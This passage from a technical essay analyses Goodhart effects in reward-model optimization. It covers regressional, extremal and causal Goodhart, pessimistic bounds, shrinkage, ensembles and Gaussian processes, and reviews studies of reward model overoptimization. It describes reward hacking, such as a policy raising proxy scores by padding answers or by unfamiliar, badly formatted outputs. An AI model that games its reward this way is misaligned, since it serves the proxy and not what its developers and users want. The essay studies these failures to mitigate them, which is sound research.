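Shrinkage also leaves the choice unchanged when all the options share a prior. Suppose three candidates score 6, 9 and 12, with the same prior and noise as before. Subtracting one standard deviation of noise gives 4, 7 and 10, while shrinkage gives 5.5, 7 and 8.5. The coach picks the candidate who scored 12 under every method, and only the estimate of how well he will do differs.

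Garrabrant accordingly advises taking the option with the highest proxy value under regressional Goodhart. The proxy will overstate that option's value, but it is still the best bet. Pessimism improves only the forecast of that value, and it doesn't always correct the forecast by the right amount. In Smith and Winkler's example, a width of 0.85 would remove the average disappointment when the three options are equal. When the gap between them is 1, the same width would make the forecast too low by 0.31.

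A better forecast can still change the choice if the chooser has an alternative outside the list. Suppose the coach could keep a current player whom he knows to be worth 9 points. The candidate with a score of 12 looks better, but his shrunken forecast is 8.5, so the coach should keep the current player. This doesn't contradict the equal-noise result, because the current player's value is known without noise. Best-of-N sampling usually has no such alternative, since the system must return one of the N answers and has only a noisy estimate of each one's value.

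### When some scores are noisier than others

A comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example of noise that changes the choice. Ten boxes contain gold coins, and each box's label shows the number of coins plus an error, which is one die roll minus another. One label shows 50 and comes from one-sided dice, so it is exact. The other nine come from 20-sided dice and show 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. The greedy chooser takes the box marked 60, but the nine boxes with noisy labels each hold 45 coins, so the box marked 50 is the best choice.

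The difference between two 20-sided dice has a standard deviation of about 8.2. With λ = 1, the lower bound of the box marked 60 is 51.8, so the pessimist makes the same mistake as the greedy chooser. With any λ above about 1.23, he takes the exact 50. Shrinkage does not use λ. The nine noisy labels have a mean of 48.6 and a variance of 71.5, of which the dice account for 66.5. This leaves about 5 for real differences between the boxes, so k is about 0.07 and the 60 shrinks to 49.4, just under 50.

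A comment on another post, *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions*, cites a 2012 paper by Denrell and Liu for the general point that if reliability varies enough between options, the highest-scoring option is predictably the wrong choice. The chooser then loses real value as well as being disappointed.

Both remedies depend on knowing which scores are noisy. If the ten labels had carried no information about the dice, no rule could have distinguished the exact 50 from other middling scores.

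### Pessimism and Bayesian shrinkage compared

Pessimism and shrinkage both adjust scores for noise, but in different ways. The table applies both to five answers, using the same prior as before (mean 5, variance 4) and λ = 1. A and B are from the earlier example, but their widths are now standard deviations of noise.

| Answer | Score | Standard deviation of noise | Lower bound | Shrunken forecast |
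|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 9 | 9.0 |
| B | 12 | 4 | 8 | 6.4 |
| R | 3 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| S | 3.5 | 4 | −0.5 | 4.7 |
| T | 16 | 4 | 12 | 7.2 |

Both rules pick A over B. For A, k is 4/5, so the forecast is 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 9. For B, k is 4/20, so the forecast is 5 + 0.2 × 7 = 6.4.

Between R and S, the pessimist picks R and the Bayesian picks S. Both scores are below the prior mean, so shrinkage raises them, and it raises S more because S's score is noisier. R is almost certainly a poor answer, but the evidence that S is poor is so weak that the best guess of its quality is still close to the average. A lower bound can never make this upward correction, because it only subtracts from the score.

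If the prior is correct and the chooser wants the highest value on average, S is the right choice. But if the true mean were below about 2.9 instead of 5, shrinkage would also favor R. The pessimist can choose R without a prior, which is an advantage when no trustworthy prior is available. A chooser can also combine the methods by shrinking each score and then subtracting λ times the remaining standard deviation. With λ = 1, this gives 2.6 for R and 2.9 for S, and R scores higher only when λ exceeds about 1.2. Some of the apparent caution in choosing R therefore comes from ignoring the prior.

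A and T show the opposite disagreement. The pessimist prefers T, whose lower bound is 12, while shrinkage cuts T to 7.2 and chooses A. Shrinkage subtracts (1 − k)(u − m), which grows with the score, because a very high score from a noisy source is more likely to be luck. The pessimist subtracts 4 from any score with this much noise, whether the score is 6 or 60. About one in 140 answers with T's noise would score 16 or more, so a search through 512 of them should find several such scores. The pessimist would choose A over T only with a λ above 2.

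This last disagreement matters most for optimization. In a long list, the leading scores are nearly all above the mean, so pairs like R and S seldom affect the choice, while scores like T's become common. A λ that works for a handful of options can therefore be too small for hundreds. A margin of 1.96 standard deviations covers a single normal error 95% of the time, but covering all 512 errors at once with the same probability takes about 3.9.

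### Errors with heavy tails

With normal noise, the chooser can always make the width large enough at moderate cost. Some kinds of noise are less accommodating. Suppose a scorer's error usually has a standard deviation of 1, but in 1% of cases the scorer malfunctions and the standard deviation is 20. Every answer has the same chance of a malfunction, and the prior is the same as before. Bayes' rule then gives these forecasts:

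| Score | Chance of a malfunction, given the score | Forecast of the true value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 8.9 |
| 12 | 12% | 9.9 |
| 15 | 96% | 5.4 |
| 20 | almost 100% | 5.1 |

Up to about 12, a higher score suggests a better answer. Beyond that, it mostly indicates that the scorer has malfunctioned, and an answer with a score of 20 is hardly better than one picked at random. Choosing the highest-scoring answer is therefore a bad rule, even though every answer has the same noise distribution. Pessimism with a single width doesn't help, because subtracting the same amount from every score still ranks the 20 above the 12.

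The general concept behind this example is a *heavy-tailed* distribution. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) uses the standard definition, by which the error is heavy-tailed if, for every t > 0, the product of eᵗˣ and the probability of an error above x grows without limit as x grows. This means the probability of a large error shrinks more slowly than any exponential. The normal distribution is light-tailed, while a power law is heavy-tailed, such as one where the probability of an error above x falls like 1/x³.

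A width chosen for normal errors can fail badly when errors are heavy-tailed. Among 512 normal errors, the chance that any exceeds 4 standard deviations is about 1.6%. If the errors instead follow Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a common heavy-tailed bell curve, rescaled to have the same standard deviation, the chance rises to about 79%. Bringing it back to 1.6% would require a width of about 19 standard deviations. The coverage condition could then hold, but a guarantee of losing at most twice the width, or 38 standard deviations, would be of little use.

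*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) works out how the tail of the error affects the link between proxy and goal. It considers only the top fraction α of options by proxy score and examines whether proxy and goal are still correlated within that group as α shrinks. The paper calls the result a *weak* Goodhart's law if the correlation approaches zero and a *strong* one if it turns negative.

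When the goal and the error are both normally distributed, the correlation between goal and score among the selected options goes to zero as selection becomes stricter, but extremely slowly. When the goal lies between 0 and 1 and the error follows a power law, the correlation turns negative. For example, if the error's density falls like 1/x⁵ and only options scoring above 10 are selected, an option worth 0 needs an error above 10. Such errors average 13.3, so the selected options worth 0 have an average score of 13.3. An option worth 1 needs an error above only 9. Such errors average 12, so the selected options worth 1 have an average score of 13, which is lower than the average for options worth 0. As selection becomes stricter, the average true value rises, then drops sharply, and ends where it would have been without selection.

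For power-law errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest as a rough guide selecting no smaller a fraction of the options than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation between proxy and goal over all options. With ρ = 0.99, that is 14% of the options, and selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. Under their corresponding guide for normal errors, ρ = 0.99 allows selection down to about one option in 50 billion. A high correlation on ordinary data is therefore of little use for judging how hard one can optimize unless one also knows the tail of the error.

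If true values have a thicker tail than the errors, an option with an extremely high score usually has an extremely high true value too. El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that the correlation between score and true value then approaches 1.

In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) changed the definitions to refer to the goal's average value. In a *benign* effect, the correlation fades but the goal still rises to its maximum. A *weak* effect keeps the goal below its maximum, and a *strong* one drives it to its minimum. Normally distributed noise is benign if its variance is smaller than the goal's, even if the noise is correlated with the goal. With Var(V) = 4 and Var(e) = 1, raising a high threshold on U by one point raises average V by about 0.8 points when noise and goal are independent, and by about 0.71 when their covariance is 1.

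Their heavy-tailed example is less reassuring. They made large errors more likely for low-value options, and selection then drove the average true value towards zero. The average fell faster with lighter tails in this example, the reverse of what the independent case would suggest. The harm from errors therefore depends on which options have them as well as on tail thickness.

### Noise that depends on the true value

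Kwa and colleagues give an example without heavy tails in which selection achieves nothing. True values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The proxy adds zero-mean normal noise with variance 4 to options with true values between −1 and 1 and no noise to the rest, so it is unbiased at every true value. About one option in 800 is in that range and scores above 6 because of noise, while only one in a billion has a true value above 6. Nearly every option that scores above 6 therefore has a true value between −1 and 1, and as the threshold rises, the average true value of the selected options tends to zero.

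Suppose a pessimist can tell which scores are noisy and compares a noisy 6 with an exact 2. With λ = 1, the lower bounds are 4 and 2, so he picks the noisy option, which is worth at most 1. With λ = 3, the bounds are 0 and 2, and he picks correctly. But a long enough search will find a noisy 10, whose lower bound is 4 even with λ = 3, and he will choose wrongly again. A Bayesian who knew how the noise arose would never forecast more than 1 for any noisy option, so he would always take the exact 2. Knowing the size of the noise can postpone this failure, but preventing it requires knowing what kind of option produces the noise.

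### How heavy the tails of reward models are

The penalty for moving a language model away from the original usually depends on the *KL divergence*, which averages log(p/q) over the trained model's outputs, where p is an output's new probability and q its old one. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the original model, some trained models get an arbitrarily high proxy reward at almost no KL divergence. When the heavy tail comes from error in the proxy, these models may be no better than the original, and the penalty can't prevent this outcome.

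Suppose the original model produces an output scoring above t with probability 1/t³, and a new model raises that probability to 10/t while keeping everything else in proportion. These outputs contribute at least 10 to the new model's average score. The new model's divergence from the original is about 0.15 when t = 1,000 and about 0.0003 when t = 1,000,000. The same gain therefore requires less divergence when the outputs are rarer and more extreme.

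Kwa and colleagues' evidence suggests that current reward models mostly avoid this, though the models they tested are small and date from around 2023. One reward model's scores for 16,000 outputs of a chat model looked roughly normally distributed. On 30,000 strings of random tokens, the scores from one of their two reward models again looked normal, and those from the other were ambiguous. They then searched directly for strings with very high scores. The best one scored 2.2, against an average of 0.3 for the chat model's ordinary outputs. It was so improbable under the chat model that producing it 1% of the time would raise the average score by only about 0.02, at a divergence of about 13 from the chat model.

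These tests measured the reward, not its error, which nobody can observe without knowing the true value. A light-tailed reward makes a light-tailed error likely but not certain. Kwa and colleagues also note that, by their own theorem, independent light-tailed errors cannot make the true reward fall as optimization increases, yet Gao and colleagues saw it fall. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on the true value, in which case the plain noise model would not apply.

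### Averaging scores and subtracting their spread

Developers can use an ensemble to address noise in two ways, which are easy to confuse because they often appear in one formula. Averaging the members' scores reduces the noise, while subtracting the spread of their scores reorders the options without reducing the noise.

Suppose true values have variance 1, and each judge's error is independent and normal with variance 1. If a single judge scores 16 answers, the top-scoring one is worth 1.25 more than a random answer on average. Averaging five judges' scores cuts the noise variance to 0.2 and raises this gain to 1.61, compared with 1.77 for perfect scores. The improvement comes from a better ranking and requires no pessimism.

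With λ = 1, the variance rule subtracts the sample variance of the five scores from their mean. The noise is the same for every answer, so an ideal penalty would leave their ranking unchanged. But the variance estimated from five scores has a relative error of about 71%, as before, so subtracting it adds 0.71², or 0.5, to the noise variance, raising it from 0.2 to 0.7. This undoes more than half of the noise reduction from averaging. It may partly explain why Eisenstein and colleagues found that the plain mean usually did at least as well as the more cautious rules.

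The penalty is worth applying when the noise differs between answers by more than the error in estimating it. If the judges' errors have variance 1 on one answer and 16 on another, five judges are nearly always enough to identify the noisier answer.

Subtraction can also help with heavy-tailed errors if the width is calculated from each answer's own scores and the judges err independently. Suppose four judges give a bad answer 7 and a fifth malfunctions and gives it 27, while all five give a rival 9. The bad answer wins on the average, 11 to 9. Its scores have a standard deviation of 8.9, so subtracting one standard deviation reduces it to 2.1 and the rival wins. Subtracting the same fixed width from both answers would leave the bad one ahead. The minimum also favors the rival, by 9 to 7, and so does the median, which is not a pessimistic rule.

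## Extremal Goodhart and scores outside the learned range

In extremal Goodhart, optimization reaches options where the proxy is systematically wrong, usually because its builder had no data on them. This differs from noise, which misleads a chooser even where the proxy is right on average. A lower confidence bound can keep the chooser away from such options, but only if its width grows with distance from the data, and faster than the score does. Many commonly used widths do not meet this condition.

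### Model insufficiency and change of regime

Manheim and Garrabrant divide extremal Goodhart into two subtypes. In *model insufficiency*, the same relation between options and the goal holds everywhere, but the learned version is too simple or rests on too few observations. For example, a learner may fit a low-degree polynomial because the higher-order terms are small in the observed region. Selecting for a high score then leads to options where those terms are large.

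In *change of regime*, the relation itself changes past some boundary. In their model, V(x) is U(x) plus one constant up to a threshold score, and U(x) plus a different constant above it. Their example is the relation between height and wind speed, which changes above the atmospheric boundary layer, the lowest part of the atmosphere. A rule learned near the ground can be exactly right there and still be wrong higher up.

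More data from the observed region can eventually show that a model is insufficient, because the terms it neglects are small there but not zero, although such data cannot reveal a change of regime that begins outside that region.

### A straight line fitted to a curve

Suppose a grower must choose a dose of fertilizer. A dose of s raises the yield by V = s − s²/20, so the best dose is 10, which adds 5, and any dose above 20 is worse than none. The grower doesn't know this formula, but she has the results of 1,000 trials, with doses spread evenly from 0 to 4 and noise with a standard deviation of 1.

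The best-fitting straight line for such data is, on average, U = 0.13 + 0.8s. Between s = 0 and s = 4, its error is at most about 0.13, which is small compared with the noise. A standard test would detect the curvature in slightly under half of such data sets. But at s = 40, the line predicts an effect of 32, when the true effect is −40.

The usual formula for the standard error of the line at dose s is

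√(1/1000 + (s − 2)²/1333),

where 2 is the average dose in the trials and 1333 is the sum of the squared distances from it. At s = 40 this gives 1.04, so a lower bound two standard errors below the line is about 30. The proxy error is 72 and the width is 2.

This width grows with distance, from 0.13 at s = 4 to 2.1 at s = 40. But far from the data, each extra unit of dose adds 0.8 to the prediction and only 0.055 to the width. The lower bound therefore keeps rising, and the pessimist picks the largest dose available, as the greedy grower does. To prevent this, she would have to subtract more than 29 standard errors.

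The same problem affects the Bayesian last layer described earlier, whose width has this form. Doubling all of an answer's features doubles both the score and the width, so a lower bound that is positive in some direction rises without limit further in that direction. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) derives a pessimistic best-of-N rule from a bound of this general kind, and its guarantee depends on how well the data cover the best answers.

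The standard error is small because it measures only uncertainty about *which* straight line is correct, not about whether the relation is straight. Fitting several lines to resampled data would not help, since they would all extrapolate alike. More trials in the same range would make the problem worse, because the width would shrink while the error at s = 40 stayed at 72.

### Widths that grow fast enough

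One remedy is to fit a richer model. If the grower adds a squared term, the prediction at s = 40 is right on average, and two standard errors are 77 instead of 2. The uncertainty is larger because the data leave the curvature uncertain, and a small error in the curvature has a large effect at a dose ten times beyond the observed range.

Another remedy is a *Gaussian process*, which treats the whole unknown function as random. It assumes that the values at two options are correlated, and that the correlation fades as the options get further apart. Observations therefore inform the estimate nearby and have almost no effect far away, where the estimate and its uncertainty return to the prior. Suppose the grower's prior gives every dose an effect of 0 with a standard deviation of 5, and the correlation between doses a distance d apart is e^(−d/10). If the estimate at s = 4 is m with variance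 v, then at a distance d beyond it,

estimate = m e^(−d/10),

variance = 25(1 − e^(−d/5)) + v e^(−d/5).

The table compares the three lower bounds, each two standard deviations below the average estimate.

| Dose s | True effect | Lower bound, line | Lower bound, quadratic | Lower bound, Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 4.2 | 4.7 | 3.4 | −3.2 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 7.7 | 1.6 | −6.6 |
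| 20 | 0.0 | 15.1 | −17.1 | −9.2 |
| 40 | −40.0 | 30.1 | −116.5 | −9.9 |

With the quadratic model, the pessimist picks a dose of about 6, slightly outside the observed range, and gains 4.2. With the Gaussian process, she picks a dose of about 3.9, just inside the range, and gains 3.1.

The Gaussian process is also wrong about s = 40, where its lower bound is 30 above the truth, so the coverage condition fails at that dose. This does no harm, because the bound there is still far below the bound at familiar doses, and she never picks it. But that depends on the prior. If she had started out believing that an untried dose adds 20, give or take 5, the lower bound far from the data would be about 10, and she would choose a dose she knew nothing about.

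The two remedies give different results when the effect changes abruptly outside the tested doses. Suppose the effect is exactly 0.8s up to a dose of 10 and 50 lower beyond it, so that a dose of 40 has an effect of −18. With a million trials at doses between 0 and 4, the quadratic model would correctly find no curvature in that range, but at s = 40 it would predict 32 with a width of only 2.4. The Gaussian process would still have a lower bound of about −10 at that dose, because any number of trials between 0 and 4 would hardly affect its estimate there.

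Distance-aware widths can rule out good options, because extrapolation often works for some distance beyond the data before it fails. In the original example, the best dose was 10, and the Gaussian process kept the cautious grower well below it. If the largest dose on offer had been anything between 4 and 16, the greedy grower, who extrapolated from a straight line, would have done better than the cautious one.

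Distance also has to be measured using a variable that reflects the change. Manheim and Garrabrant mention gauges that read too low when the wind exceeds their design limits. Suppose a gauge rated for 50 metres per second reads 45 in a wind of 60. The reading looks ordinary, so a width based on the distance between readings would be small even though the wind exceeds the gauge's limit.

### Unseen terrain in inverse reward design

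*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) applied the same idea to hand-written reward functions. The test used Lavaland, a grid world with target squares, grass, dirt and lava. A designer wants a robot to reach the target quickly, keep off the grass and avoid lava. She writes a reward function that works well in a training world without lava, and the robot then has to act in a world with lava.

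Inverse reward design treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, whereas a greedy robot would take it literally in the new world. The robot works out how probable each possible true reward function is, given that the designer chose the written one for the training world. Because lava never appeared there, her choice is almost no evidence about lava's value, so the robot remains uncertain about it.

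The robot then plans cautiously. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists several ways to do this, such as maximizing the worst-case reward of each state or of a whole path. Suppose the direct path crosses two lava squares and the detour loses 6 points in extra steps. If lava could be worth anything from −10 to +10 per square, the direct path could lose 20 points, so the robot takes the detour. If the robot averaged over the same possibilities instead, it would value lava at 0 and take the direct path.

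The robot avoided the lava in two versions of the test where a feature marked lava as a separate terrain, and in two harder versions where it had to rely on raw observations. The method handled a change of regime, though in a very small world where the new terrain looked different from the old. It would also have avoided a harmless new terrain, because the designer's reward function doesn't distinguish it from lava.

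### Overoptimization curves

The classic evidence for reward models comes from Gao and colleagues, who measured how the true reward changes as optimization gets stronger. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the *gold* model, in place of people. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 100,000 pairs of answers labelled by the gold model, then optimized language models against the proxies and tracked the gold score.

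The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the gold score approximately followed

d(α − βd) for best-of-N sampling, and

d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β depend on the reward model. The divergence for best-of-N is log N − (N − 1)/N. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the gold score peaks at 1 when N is about 150 and drops to 0.66 at N = 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula from data up to N = 1,000 and then tested it successfully at values up to 60,000.

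"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes part of the gap between proxy and gold scores to regressional Goodhart, which limits α, the coefficient for the early rise in gold score. It suggests that the later fall, governed by β, is mainly extremal Goodhart. As the language model changes, its answers become less like those the reward model was trained on, and the relation the reward model learned weakens. β fell steadily as the reward models got larger, which supports this explanation if larger models extrapolate better. But this is an interpretation of the curves, and showing that the error grows with distance from the training data would require measuring that distance separately for each answer.

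The experiment also tested a KL penalty. It made the gold score level off earlier, but the score at any given divergence was the same with or without the penalty, so the effect was like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings. A KL penalty discourages every departure from the original model, whether or not the reward model can score the resulting answers accurately. A lower confidence bound could in principle do better by discouraging only the departures that the reward model scores inaccurately.

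### Ensembles against the same curves

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues repeated this set-up with open models to test whether pessimism removes the fall. They used a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model and trained ensembles of five smaller proxies. In some runs they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between human judges.

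In best-of-N sampling, gold scores did not fall at any N up to 12,500 with the minimum or variance rule, but they did fall with the mean when the labels were noisy. With noisy labels, the ensembles' final gold scores were up to about 75% higher than the average from optimizing single reward models.

In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, the pessimistic rules only reduced the fall in gold score. A small penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01, prevented the fall without noticeably reducing performance. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which lowered the final gold score considerably.

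One plausible reason for the difference is that best-of-N can only choose among answers that the original model already produces, while reinforcement learning can move step by step to answers that the original model would almost never give. The ensemble members started from the same pretrained network and differed only in the random seed for their final layer and the order of their data. Their disagreement may have grown quickly enough to protect choices near the original model, but not far from it. Later experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, with more varied ensembles, are consistent with this explanation.

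*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) greatly reduces the computation an ensemble needs by giving all the members one shared network and a separate final layer each. It then takes the minimum of their scores. However, the members' scores cannot diverge over a difference that the shared network's features leave out.

*Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism* (2025) built pessimism into the training objective instead. It compared two pessimistic methods with two standard ones on summarization and helpful-assistant tasks, with a Gemini language model as the judge. Only the standard methods needed strong KL regularization to avoid reward hacking. This agrees with the earlier finding on the size of the penalty, though the judge may share some errors with the rewards it is used to check.

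### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

Yu and colleagues (ICLR 2026) use a width based on prediction error, which directly measures how far an answer is from familiar ones. A small network, the *predictor*, learns to predict features from the reward model's tenth layer. It trains on the language model's own answers to GSM8K training problems, so the method needs prompts but no human labels. The width is the squared prediction error multiplied by λ. Yu and colleagues call the method *caution*, the reverse of curiosity, a technique in which a learning system seeks out situations it predicts poorly.

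They also prove a result for a simplified case. Suppose each answer has a familiar feature a and an unfamiliar feature z, which are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. The true reward is a, but the reward model gives a + z. With 512 answers, the best one has a true reward of 3.04 on average, and the greedy choice averages 2.15. Subtracting |z| from each score before choosing raises that average to at least 2.8. As the number of answers N grows, the greedy choice's shortfall from the best answer grows in proportion to √(log N), while the pessimistic choice's shortfall stays below a fixed limit.

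The theorem assumes that the reward model is exactly right about familiar features and that the true reward doesn't depend on unfamiliar ones. If the model overrated a familiar feature, pessimistic optimization would go wrong as much as greedy optimization. It would also miss any improvement from unfamiliar features that made answers better.

The experiments used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open language model, with N up to 512, and most used a single reward model. Yu and colleagues trained the predictor only on GSM8K but also tested it on MATH-500, which has harder mathematics problems, and on BigBench-Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks mostly outside mathematics. The table gives the peak accuracy over all values of N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512, in percent.

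| Test set | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3, then 71.5 | 82.6, then 81.1 | 81.3, then 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 13.6, then 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3, then 1.7 | 18.5, then 11.0 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

On GSM8K, adding the penalty raised final accuracy by 9.6 points and also raised peak accuracy, so it did more than stop the search early. On BigBench-Hard, it partly reversed a near-total collapse, even though the predictor had not been trained on similar tasks.

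The penalty helped much less when it used features from a randomly initialized network instead of the reward model's, with a best final accuracy of 74.9% on GSM8K. Distance in arbitrary features is evidently a poor guide to whether the reward model is reliable. Predictors that copied the reward model's architecture also did worse than simpler ones, reaching final accuracies of 78.4% and 80.2% compared with 81.3% to 82.2%, even though their prediction error was about half as large. A better predictor can also reproduce the features of unfamiliar answers, in which case the width no longer grows with distance.

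### When the penalty alone wins

On MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard, the best method ignored the reward model's score and picked the answer with the smallest prediction error. This result fits poorly with the view that the penalty accounts for uncertainty about the score. If the score were useful and the penalty only corrected it, ignoring the score should have worsened performance.

The penalty must therefore provide information of its own. At N = 1 there is only one answer to choose, so all three methods have the same accuracy, apart from sampling error. On BigBench-Hard this accuracy can't be above 17.3%, the lowest of the three methods' peaks. The penalty alone reached 22.1% at N = 512, so the most familiar of 512 answers was correct more often than an answer picked at random.

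Formatting probably explains some of this. The GSM8K prompt asks for the final number after a specific marker, and Yu and colleagues note that the penalty filters out badly formatted answers. In one of their examples, the reward model ranked a long, incorrect answer without the marker first among 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. On other problems, they also found that elaborate answers that ignored the required format received high rewards. If the grading counts a correct number in the wrong format as a failure, preferring familiar answers will raise accuracy without judging the reasoning any better.

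Familiarity may also be related to correctness. A model that usually solves a problem will produce many similar correct solutions, and unusual answers will more often contain mistakes. If so, the penalty works somewhat like a vote among the model's own answers, and it should do badly on problems where the typical answer is wrong.

In either case, the penalty acts as a second proxy, and the weight it should get depends on how bad the first proxy is. In the paper's tests of different weights, λ is apparently the penalty's share of the total, since λ = 0 uses only the reward model and λ = 1 uses only the penalty. The best λ on GSM8K was 0.8, which gives the penalty four times the reward model's weight. (The paper's text gives λ = 0.2 for the main experiments, but its list of settings gives 0.8, which matches the main results.) On the other two sets, the penalty alone beat the combination. Choosing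 the best λ requires some correct answers, and a developer who relies on a reward model may have few of them.

These experiments are good evidence that staying close to familiar answers protects best-of-N sampling from a weak reward model. They are weaker evidence for lower confidence bounds themselves, because the penalty alone accounts for 8.8 of the 9.6 points gained on GSM8K at N = 512. A fairer test of the bound would use a task where the best answers are unusual and the reward model can recognize some of them, since a rule based only on familiarity should do worse on such a task.

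Yu and colleagues compared their penalty with earlier methods that keep the distribution of chosen answers close to the original model's. They argue that the earlier methods are too cautious because they penalize all unusual answers equally. When they combined their penalty with these methods on GSM8K, the results were about as stable as with the penalty alone.

### Conservative training before optimization

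Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, report a case in which caution made overoptimization worse. They trained copies of a 14-billion-parameter language model by direct preference optimization, with the coefficient β set to 0.31, 1 or 2.38. A larger β keeps the trained model closer to its starting point. They then trained each copy further on GSM8K problems, with the mean score of three small reward models as the reward, and compared that score with the model's accuracy.

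They measure damage by adding up the periods in which reward was ahead of accuracy, each relative to its starting value. This total rose from 31.1 at the lowest β to 43.0 and then 145.8. They conclude that conservative training leaves a model more open to reward hacking later.

This β is a training coefficient, and the method never lowers an answer's score to account for uncertainty. The later stage maximizes the ensemble's mean, with a penalty for moving away from the first-stage model. The experiment therefore tests the common assumption that a model which starts close to familiar behaviour will be safer to optimize, rather than testing pessimistic optimization in the sense used here.

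Even on that question, the evidence is weak. Sahoo and colleagues tested three levels, and three numbers fall into increasing order by chance one time in six, so the reported significance below 0.05 can't come from their order alone. The strength of the later penalty also depends on β, so the runs differ in more than their starting points. The difference between relative reward and relative accuracy was negative for most of the training, and the damage measure ignores those periods. At the lowest β, the difference reached about −3 million, which suggests division by a starting value close to zero.

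There is also reason to doubt the proposed explanation that a larger β narrows the range of answers and pushes them outside the reward models' training data. The proof in the paper's appendix implies that a larger β widens the range, and the measured range was almost the same at all three levels. As β rose, the answers' average distance from the training data fell from 0.175 to 0.163.

The ensemble still disagreed more about those closer answers, with an average spread of 2.09 at the highest β and 1.80 at the lowest. If that result holds with more levels and repeated runs, distance from the training data and ensemble disagreement would rank the three models in opposite orders. A pessimist using distance as the width would then give the smallest penalty to the model that would get the largest penalty if the width were disagreement.

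## Causal Goodhart and correlations that do not survive intervention

In causal Goodhart, someone raises an option's score through an action that leaves the goal unchanged. The score can then mislead even if the option looks like thousands of others in the data. The usual lower confidence bound gives little protection because its width reflects how precisely the data determine the correlation between score and goal, and the estimated correlation can be exactly right. A chooser can widen the bound to allow for causal uncertainty, but how much to widen it has to come from an assumption or an experiment.

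### Three places to intervene

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish three cases by what the regulator changes.

The first is a *shared cause* of the metric and the goal. In their example, scores on two tests are correlated, partly because some students are better at taking tests. If a teacher trains that skill, scores on both tests may rise, but the correlation between them is likely to fall. In the extreme case, where the teacher brings every student to the same maximum level, the scores can be related only through the noise in each test. Students may well be better off, but it becomes a problem if the teacher keeps using one test to predict the other.

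In the *intermediary* case, the goal affects a middle variable, which affects the metric. Suppose a doctor wants to cure an infection and checks progress with a thermometer. The infection raises the patient's temperature, which raises the reading. A drug that only reduces fever will lower the reading without treating the infection, and from then on the reading is a poor indicator of recovery.

In *metric manipulation*, the regulator changes the metric and nothing else, as when a teacher alters grades or the doctor cools the thermometer. (A student who alters grades for his own ends is an adversary, and belongs to the next section.)

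Someone who only selects, without intervening, can also have the wrong causal picture. For example, they may believe that the metric causes the goal when both share a cause. Manheim and Garrabrant class the resulting errors as regressional or extremal.

### Padding an answer

Gao and colleagues suggest an example for reward models, in which informativeness makes answers both longer and better, so that length predicts quality without causing it. To put numbers on this, let X be an answer's informativeness, V its quality and L its length, with

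V = X + e₁ and L = X + e₂.

X and the two noise terms are independent and normal, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The covariance of V and L is then Var(X) = 1, and the variance of L is 2, so regressing quality on length gives the proxy U = 0.5L.

With 10,000 answers, a developer can estimate this slope precisely. Quality has a variance of 2, and length accounts for a quarter of it, which leaves 1.5. The standard error of the slope is √(1.5/(10,000 × 2)), or 0.0087. Padding an answer by 2 units has a predicted gain of 2 × 0.5 = 1.0 with a standard error of 0.017, so a lower bound two standard errors below the prediction is about 0.97. The true gain is 0, because padding changes neither X nor e₁.

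More data make the bound more misleading, and with a million answers it rises to 0.997. A pessimist would have to subtract 58 standard errors before declining to pad if it had 10,000 answers, and 577 if it had a million.

The other widths from earlier sections do no better. Five reward models, each fitted to its own 10,000 answers, would predict gains that differ by only about 0.02, so all the evaluators share this error. An average answer padded by 2 units is also not far from the data, since it is 1.4 standard deviations above the mean length and about 8% of natural answers are longer. The scatter of individual answers around the line has a standard deviation of 1.22, but it is the same at every length, so widths based on it would cancel when two options are compared.

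A distance-aware width would eventually stop the padding. The longest of 10,000 natural answers is typically about 5.4 units above the mean, and the width would grow quickly beyond that. Up to roughly that point, the pessimist could keep padding answers without improving them, and would make them worse if readers dislike padding.

The same proxy gain can correspond to very different true gains, depending on how an average answer is replaced by one that is 2 units longer:

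| Method | Gain in proxy | Average gain in quality |
|---|---|---|
| Select a naturally longer answer | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Make the answer more informative by 2 units | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Pad the answer | 1.0 | 0 |

On average, the proxy predicts the effect of selection exactly. It underestimates the benefit of raising informativeness, an intervention on the shared cause. But if the developer raises every answer to X = 2, long answers are no better than short ones, so selecting by length no longer helps.

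Selecting by length can also gain less than expected without any intervention, if the candidates vary less in informativeness than the answers in the data did. This may well be true of drafts that one language model writes for one prompt. When Var(X) among the candidates is 0.25, the slope falls to 0.25/1.25 = 0.2. Manheim and Garrabrant say the case where X is fixed resembles extremal Goodhart, since the regime has changed.

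### Which uncertainty is missing

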